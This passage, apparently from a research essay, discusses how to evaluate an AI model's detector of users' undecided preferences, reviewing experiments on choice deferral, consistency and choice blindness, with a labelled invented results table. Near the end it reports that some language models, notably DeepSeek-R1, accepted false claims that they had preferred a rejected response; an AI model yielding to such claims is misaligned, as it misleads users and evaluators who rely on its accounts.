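If the signals measured the same condition, they should give roughly similar estimates of how common it is. But the estimates range very widely across the earlier experiments that Nielsen and Rigotti review, which include work by Cohen, Costa-Gomes, Cubitt and others.

| How people could show that they lacked a preference | Share who did so at least once |
|---|---|
| "I do not know", after which the experimenter chose | about 10% |
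| Paying a small cost to put off choosing headphones | 35% |
| "I don't know" about gambles, which an algorithm then ignored | 39% |
| Randomizing in several neighbouring rows of a price list | 50% to 75% |
| "Not sure" in a price list, while still naming a switching point | 87% |

(A price list offers the same option against a rising series of sums of money.)

Nielsen and Rigotti consider their 39% to be in line with the other estimates, but a range from 10% to 87% is weak agreement. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because the share of people who do something at least once depends on how many chances they get. If everyone flagged 3% of comparisons at random, 26% of people would flag at least one if they saw ten comparisons, and 78% would if they saw fifty.

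The answers also differ in their consequences. People who said "I do not know" in the earliest experiments gave up the decision to the experimenter. In the price list with the highest figure, saying "not sure" had no consequences. One underlying condition could produce all these numbers if people need to be more undecided before they give an answer with greater consequences. In that case, nearly everyone who pays to defer a choice should also say "not sure" about it when that has no consequences. If many people who pay to defer say they are sure, the two answers measure different things. Testing this requires asking the same people the same questions by each method, which Nielsen and Rigotti also recommend.

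An assistant's developers have to choose which signal to match when they set a detector's cut-off. A detector tuned to match free "not sure" answers will flag far more care home choices than one tuned to match paid deferrals, and the developers can't use agreement between the signals to decide which is right.

### Ruling out the rivals

Ruling out closeness in value deserves the most effort, because closeness could make nearly all the signals in the first table agree. One check compares home A with A+, a slightly improved version. The two are close in value, but there is no trade-off and A+ is clearly better, so no signal should appear. Another check raises both of A's scores by 0.8 and compares it with B again. A user with an exact weight of 0.55 should then stop hesitating, while one with weights from 0.4 to 0.7 should still hesitate. If the detector's flags and the user's "can't say" answers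 both disappear after this improvement, both were probably caused by a close call.

Complexity is easier to test, because the evaluator can change the description without changing the options. Half the users could see each home's monthly fee as one figure, and the other half could see it as a base rate with three surcharges. The user's preference between the homes is the same either way, so a detector that flags the second version more often is partly measuring how hard the arithmetic is. If the signals agree only in the second version, their agreement should not count as evidence that the detector works.

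Whether someone randomizes depends more on the person than on the pair of options. Adeney cites an experiment with repeated questions in which 17% of people never mixed their answers and 52% always did. In another experiment Adeney cites, more than 70% of the mixtures people made between two sums of money gave some chance to the smaller sum. Nobody is undecided about whether they want more money, so randomization needs to be checked on pairs where the preference is clear before it can support any other signal.

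In Adeney's own experiment, people mixed two lotteries and later mixed one of them with the result. Adeney attributes about 75% of mixing to settled preferences with noise, but random second answers would have fitted that explanation 68% of the time. The share that fitted a taste for mixtures rose from 15% to 24% when participants learned that their own mixtures would come up again. The experiment is better evidence that mixing has several causes than that noise is the main one.

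Two signals can also agree just because both pick out people who are generally indecisive. In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, only 39% of participants used the flag at least once. About three quarters would have done so if the flags had been spread evenly over participants, so some people are evidently more willing than others to say "I don't know".

A result from Adeney shows how two signals of indeterminacy can seem to agree about a pair of lotteries because some people skip more questions than others. Participants could skip a question and accept an undisclosed lottery instead. Those who had skipped a question also skipped a closely related one 24% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had answered it. But only 44% of participants skipped anything in the first part, and those who did skipped about 20% of their questions on average. Random skipping at that rate within this group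 would produce most of the agreement.

Inattention inflates individual signals but is less of a threat to the agreement between them. When one gamble paid more whatever happened, Nielsen and Rigotti's participants ranked it higher only 89% of the time. An error rate of 8% per answer would make people reverse about 15% of their choices, close to the 14% Nielsen and Rigotti observed. But careless clicks would occur on easy and hard comparisons alike, so they can't explain why reversals and flags cluster on the same comparisons.

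An evaluator can shuffle the data to check whether two signals agree only because some users are indecisive or some pairs are hard. Suppose a detector and users' "can't say" answers both flag 60 of 1,000 choices. The evaluator first shuffles each user's "can't say" answers among the pairs that user saw. If the two still overlap on about 60 choices, the agreement reflects only which users are indecisive. The evaluator then restores the data and shuffles the answers to each pair among the users who saw it. If the overlap is again about 60, the agreement reflects only which pairs are hard.

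Suppose instead that 20 double flags remain after the first shuffle and 45 after the second. Most of the agreement then comes from the pairs themselves, and only about 15 double flags depend on which user faced which pair. Those 15 are the best evidence that the detector responds to a particular user's preference. The second shuffle is a strict test. Some pairs may leave nearly everyone without a preference, and the shuffle discards agreement about those pairs along with agreement about difficulty.

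## What happens when the decision is handed back

The assistant usually hands a flagged decision back to the user, so the evaluator can also watch what the user does next. If the flags are right, deferring on flagged choices should affect users' behaviour differently from deferring on other choices.

Three predictions follow from the argument. A user who can't rank the two care homes should sometimes give something up for the chance to decide later. Once the flagged choices are removed, the user's remaining choices should contradict each other less often. And a user who returns to a flagged choice should decide slowly, and small things, such as which home the assistant lists first, should be able to change the decision. This last prediction is consistent with the small-improvement argument, in which a better bus connection leaves the user undecided, because a returning user has to pick a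 home and, without a ranking, may go by whatever comes to mind first.

All three predictions assume that people with settled preferences would behave differently.

### Two bargains and no purchase

The best-known evidence that undecided people put off choices comes from *Choice under Conflict* (Tversky and Shafir, 1992). *Reason-based choice* (Shafir, Simonson and Tversky, 1993) describes the experiments. In one, students imagined passing a shop with a one-day sale of CD players.

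| On offer | Would wait |
|---|---|
| A popular Sony at $99 | 34% |
| The Sony, and a top-of-the-line Aiwa at $169 | 46% |
| The Sony, and an inferior Aiwa at $105 | 24% |

If someone would rather buy the Sony than wait, adding a second good player should not make them wait. But the students who waited did so to "learn more about the various models", so some may have wanted information.

Another study dealt with that problem by showing people all 12 options in advance. They could then choose one of two student flats or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. In one pair, the flat with the lower rent had a longer journey to campus, a trade-off like the one between nearness and staffing in the care homes. In the other, the flats were equally far away and one was cheaper. Across this study and a similar one with gambles, people kept looking 64% of the time when there was a trade-off and 40%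 when there was none.

These results may not hold up. *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* reports 40 replications with 26,703 participants in total, and they cast doubt on the claim that trade-offs make people defer more. So if users put off flagged and unflagged choices equally often, an evaluator learns little about the detector, because the flags could be right and the theory of what undecided people do could be wrong.

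### A discount for deciding now

In *Are preferences complete?*, Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006) let participants commit to a lottery, commit to a sum of money, or keep both options open and choose a week later. Waiting had a small cost because committing to either option slightly increased its payoff.

Suppose each care home offers a small discount to anyone who books today. If the user ranks A at least as high as B, booking A at a discount is better than anything they could get by waiting, because next week they can only choose between A and B at full price. The same is true of B if they rank it at least as high as A. A user with complete preferences should therefore book today, and one who waits must have no ranking. Danan and Ziegelmeyer conclude that preferences are "significantly incomplete".

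Cettolin and Riedl point out that this conclusion assumes a link between incomplete preferences and a preference for flexibility. A user with complete preferences may also wait if those preferences could change during the week. Suppose the user expects a visit to fix their weight on nearness at either 0.4 or 0.7, with equal probability. If they book today, A is worth 6.2 points on average and B is worth 6.35. If they wait, they will choose B at a weight of 0.4 and A at 0.7, and get 6.8 points either way. They should therefore turn down any discount for booking today that is worth less than 0.45 points, even though their preferences today are complete and rank B first.

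### Headphones with a fee for waiting

The two experiments in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* are closer to what an assistant does, because people chose from menus of real goods and some could defer. Everyone saw all 26 menus of two or more headsets that can be made from a set of five. One group had to choose from every menu, and the other could answer "I'm not choosing now" on any menu. At the end, the experimenters drew one menu for each participant, who made a final choice from it. One in four participants won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and £0.50 in the second, while those who changed an earlier choice paid £4 or £6.

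Of the 154 people who could defer, 35% did so at least once, and those who did deferred on almost half the menus. They were willing to pay to defer, but the first experiment had 31 menus, including five with a single headset, so one deferral cost less than a penny on average. Someone who only wanted to avoid the effort of choosing from each menu could do so very cheaply.

The five single-headset menus are a useful check because deferring on them could only lose money. In that experiment, 58 people, roughly 40% of those who could defer, deferred on at least one of these menus. The main analysis excludes them, although its results also hold with them included. An evaluator who counted their deferrals as signs of indecision would be wrong about every one made on a single-headset menu.

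Participants in the first experiment knew they could try the headphones before their final choice, and those in the second knew they could not. Deferral was about as common in both, which suggests that most people were not paying for information. However, the second experiment also halved the fee, which may have made up for the missing trial.

### Fewer choices, fewer contradictions

The headphone experiments also tested whether people's remaining choices become more consistent. A person contradicts themselves if they choose headset 1 over headset 2 from one menu and the reverse from another.

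| | Forced choice | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| People with no contradictions | 57% | 71% |
| Choices to discard before the rest fit one ranking, on average | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Random choosers who would have no contradictions on the same menus | about 0% | 10% |
| First row minus third row | 57% | 61% |

The 14-point difference in the first row is statistically significant when the two experiments are combined (p = 0.018). But people who defer make fewer choices and so have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Subtracting the share of random choosers who would pass the same test reduces the difference to about 4 points. A third experiment, which used pairs of lotteries, found no overall difference in consistency between forced and free choice.

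People who had to choose also became more consistent over time, as in Dohmen and Gerasimou's experiment. Excluding everyone's first five decisions reduces the 14-point difference to 8 points.

Nielsen and Rigotti found a similar difference with gambles. Their participants compared the two reference gambles with each other and with all the others, which gave many sets of three comparisons. Counting only strict preferences, 4.0% of these sets broke transitivity when people had to choose and 1.7% did when they were free not to. Also counting answers of "exactly the same" raised the second figure to 3.3%, partly because ties create extra ways to break transitivity.

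Some of this difference comes from comparisons that people could not or did not want to rank. Of the sets of forced choices that broke transitivity, 29% included a comparison that the same person had marked "exactly the same" or "I don't know" when allowed to, compared with 22% of the sets that respected it. These percentages imply that sets with a marked comparison broke transitivity about 5.2% of the time and other sets 3.7%. Leaving out every marked set would therefore lower the rate of violations under forced choice only from 4.0% to 3.7%, so something else must have contributed to the fall to 1.7%.

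Removing difficult questions of any kind should make the remaining answers more consistent. Suppose a user makes 100 choices, of which 60 are clear, 20 are close and flagged, and 20 are equally close but unflagged. Clear choices contradict the user's other choices 5% of the time, and close ones do so 30% of the time, flagged or not, which gives 15 contradictions in total. If the assistant defers on the flagged choices, 9 contradictions remain among 80 choices, and the rate falls from 15% to 11%. Deferring on the 20 unflagged close choices would have the same effect, so the improvement is not evidence that the flag detects indeterminate preferences.

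If the flagged choices had a contradiction rate of 50%, deferring on them would still leave a contradiction rate of 11%, while deferring on the equally close ones would leave 16%. The evaluator should look for that 5-point difference. Comparing the flagged choices with choices removed at random would mostly reward the detector for finding close calls.

### Other reasons to put off a choice

Close calls can also explain the deferrals themselves. Gerasimou (2026), in *Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option*, models a chooser who has a single way of valuing the options but perceives the values with noise. In the simplest version, this person in effect inspects the options twice and chooses only if the same one wins both times. If A wins an inspection with probability P, then

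chance of deferring = 2P(1 − P),

which is also the chance that two answers to a repeated question disagree. If P follows the Bradley-Terry model, a user with an exact weight of 0.55 would put off the choice between A and B 50% of the time. They would put off the choice between A and the plainly worse home D 29% of the time. This user defers more often on the harder choice, but their underlying ranking is complete.

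Dhar (1997) also links deferral to small differences in attractiveness between options. The effect weakened when people first practised trading the options' features against money. Practice may have helped them find a preference they already had or given them a new one.

People may also want a reason more than they want information. Shafir and colleagues describe a study in which students imagined being offered a cheap holiday in Hawaii after a hard exam. Of those who imagined having passed, 54% would buy it, as would 57% of those who imagined having failed. Among those who imagined getting their results in two days, only 32% would buy it, and 61% would pay $5 to hold the offer until then. Many were apparently willing to pay to wait for news that would not have changed their decision.

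*Decision importance as a cue for deferral* reports seven experiments in which people put off important decisions more than less important ones, even when deferring cost money and brought no material benefit. The effect did not depend on conflict between the options, though it disappeared when one option was clearly dominant. Choosing a care home is one of the most important tasks an assistant gets, so users may well ask for more time even if they know which home they prefer.

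People also defer when the options are poor. Su (2023), in *Decide To Defer*, found that low average option value predicted deferral better than similarity between the options did. A user who firmly prefers home B to home A may still want to wait because both are bad.

The desire to keep options open can also work against deferral. *Attitudes toward choice with incomplete preferences* (Arlegi, Bourgeois-Gironde and Hualde, 2022) found that people's attitudes to having a choice varied with the options and with their preferences over them. The same person may like flexibility in one case and avoid having to choose in another. Some users who can't rank the homes will therefore be glad to get the decision back, while others would pay the assistant to make it. Willingness to pay for deferral would detect only the first group.

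### Randomizing the hand-back

An assistant's developer can control for most of these reasons with a randomized experiment. The detector first flags some choices, and then the assistant is assigned at random to act or defer on each choice, flagged or not. Without randomization, flagged choices would differ from the others both in difficulty and in whether the assistant acted or deferred.

Users should see the same message whenever the assistant defers. If it tells only the flagged users that they seem undecided, the message itself could make them hesitate. The assistant should also take only actions the user can undo. For example, it could hold a room free of charge at the home it thinks the user would pick, but it would be wrong to move anyone's parent into a home because of a random number.

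Two weeks later, every user sees both homes in random order and chooses again, with no penalty for switching. The evaluator records how many choose the home where they already have a room. The quantity to estimate is the interaction effect, which is the benefit of deferring on flagged choices minus the benefit of deferring on unflagged ones:

interaction = (flagged, deferred − flagged, acted on) − (unflagged, deferred − unflagged, acted on).

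The following results are invented, with 400 users in each cell.

| Choices | Kept the home after the assistant acted | Kept the home after the assistant deferred | Benefit of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60% | 78% | 18 points |
| Unflagged, drawn at random | 88% | 90% | 2 points |
| Unflagged, as close as the flagged ones | 62% | 76% | 14 points |

When flagged choices are compared with unflagged choices drawn at random, the interaction is 16 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 24. This doesn't establish that the detector works, because 88% of the users with those unflagged choices kept the home anyway, which left little room for improvement. When flagged choices are compared with equally close unflagged ones, the interaction is only 4 points, with an interval from about −5 to 13, so the detector has mostly found close calls. The developer would need about 1,000 users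 in each cell to reliably detect an 8-point interaction in this second comparison.

The evaluator could match choices for closeness using the assistant's estimate of what the user would pick if forced, for example by taking only cases in which the assistant gives A a 45% to 55% chance of being picked. This matching is imperfect because an estimate of 50% may mean that the homes are close for this user or that the assistant knows nothing about them.

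*Choice, deferral, and consistency* contains a rough version of the interaction. It compared the most and least indecisive thirds of participants, based on a self-report questionnaire. In the most indecisive third, 47% made no contradictory choices when they had to choose, compared with 78% when they could defer. In the least indecisive third, the figures were 70% and 72%. The interaction is 29 percentage points, although with these sample sizes it could be anywhere from about 3 to 55.

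This is encouraging, but it concerns indecisive people, whereas a detector has to identify particular choices. The figures also don't correct for the fact that deferring leaves fewer choices. Participants filled in the questionnaire at the end of the session, so the chance to defer may have affected their responses to statements such as "I delay deciding".

### Preferences the assistant doesn't know

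Even a large interaction, measured against equally close choices, would not show that the flagged preferences are indeterminate. Suppose every flagged user has a settled preference that the assistant can't guess. The assistant would pick the wrong home half the time if it acted, but nearly all of these users would pick the home they wanted all along if it deferred. Deferring would help unflagged users very little, because the assistant can guess their preferences. The interaction could therefore exceed 40 points even if nobody in the experiment was undecided.

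Deferring may help these users more than the undecided ones. Someone who can't rank the homes may be no happier after a week of thinking than if the assistant had chosen. A detector could therefore be excellent at finding indeterminate preferences even if deferring to the users it flags helps them only a little.

The evaluator can separate the two explanations better by adding a third condition, in which the assistant asks the user to pick A or B immediately. Users who already know their preference should do as well in this condition as with a week to think. Undecided users will also answer, but many of them should choose differently two weeks later. If 60% of flagged users keep the home when the assistant acts, 76% when it asks for an immediate answer and 78% when it gives them a week, then nearly all the benefit came from asking, and the flags probably marked the assistant's ignorance of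 preferences the users already had.

If the figures were 60%, 62% and 78%, the extra time would have mattered, which fits indecision much better. But those figures would also fit users who needed the week to visit the homes, or to discover a preference they already had. Asking users what they learned that week would help identify those who needed the visits, but wouldn't help much with those who discovered an existing preference.

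How users decide when they return is further evidence. Gerasimou argues that a delay is informative even if the person eventually chooses, and gives the example of a doctor who prescribes one of two drugs only after several reminders. The assistant should therefore record how long users take. But there is little evidence yet that undecided people are noticeably slower when they have to choose, since Nielsen and Rigotti found almost no difference.

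Small changes in the question may be more revealing. Shafir and colleagues report a study with two holiday resorts, one average in every way and the other with gorgeous beaches but very cold water and no nightlife. When people were asked which they preferred, 67% picked the second resort. When they were asked which of two reservations to cancel, only 52% kept the second resort. An evaluator could ask half the returning users which home to book and the other half which to turn down, or vary which home comes first. If the detector works, these changes should affect flagged choices more than equally close unflagged ones.

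Some undecided users will still look decisive when they return. In an experiment by Slovic that Shafir and colleagues describe, people filled in a missing amount to make two gift packages of cash and coupons equally attractive. A week later, 88% chose the package with more of whichever they considered more important, cash or coupons. An undecided user who always picks the nearer home may be following the same rule.

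### When nobody objects

It would be simpler to let the assistant act and count complaints. If users rarely object to its choices, the developer might conclude that the assistant correctly identified their preferences in unflagged cases and that they had no preference in flagged ones.

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another, are a warning against both conclusions. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to compare pairs of AI responses, as annotators do when they produce training data. Each person made 20 comparisons. In four of them, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked why they had selected it. Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%), and 39 of the 50 never did.

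| What the explanation referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The response they had rejected | 21% |
| Nothing specific to either response | 35.5% |

The second row suggests that many people who didn't object still remembered what they had liked about their original choice. Nine participants never objected during the task but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. The people who didn't object may therefore include some who forgot, some who noticed and said nothing, and some who didn't care.

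Suppose the assistant books a home for 1,000 unflagged users and 20 of them object. If everyone with the wrong home objected, the assistant made 20 mistakes, an error rate of 2%. If only 9% of them objected, it made about 220 mistakes, an error rate of 22%. The second rate is probably too high for care homes, because Wu's participants were judging unfamiliar texts with little at stake and could not see the two responses side by side when they wrote their explanations. In earlier studies that Wu cites, people noticed 13% of swaps when choosing between faces and 33% to 50% when answering moral and political questions. If half of the users with the wrong home objected, the error rate would be 4%.

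Language models would be poor substitutes for users in this test. Wu told 15 models, without pressuring them, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine accepted this in at most 1.5% of cases when their earlier answer and reasoning were in the conversation. But DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7% when its earlier answer was only a letter. A simulated user may object to the assistant's choice only because it can reread its own reasons.

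People's preferences can also change because they believe they have made a choice. Wu cites an experiment in which people chose between faces, their choices were swapped, and the swaps influenced their later choices. If the assistant tells a user "I've reserved the home you prefer", the user may come to prefer it, and undecided users may be the most easily influenced. More of them would then keep the home after the assistant acted, making the benefit of deferring on flagged choices look smaller than it is. The assistant should say only that it is holding a room, and the form two weeks later should require users to pick a home, with neither preselected.
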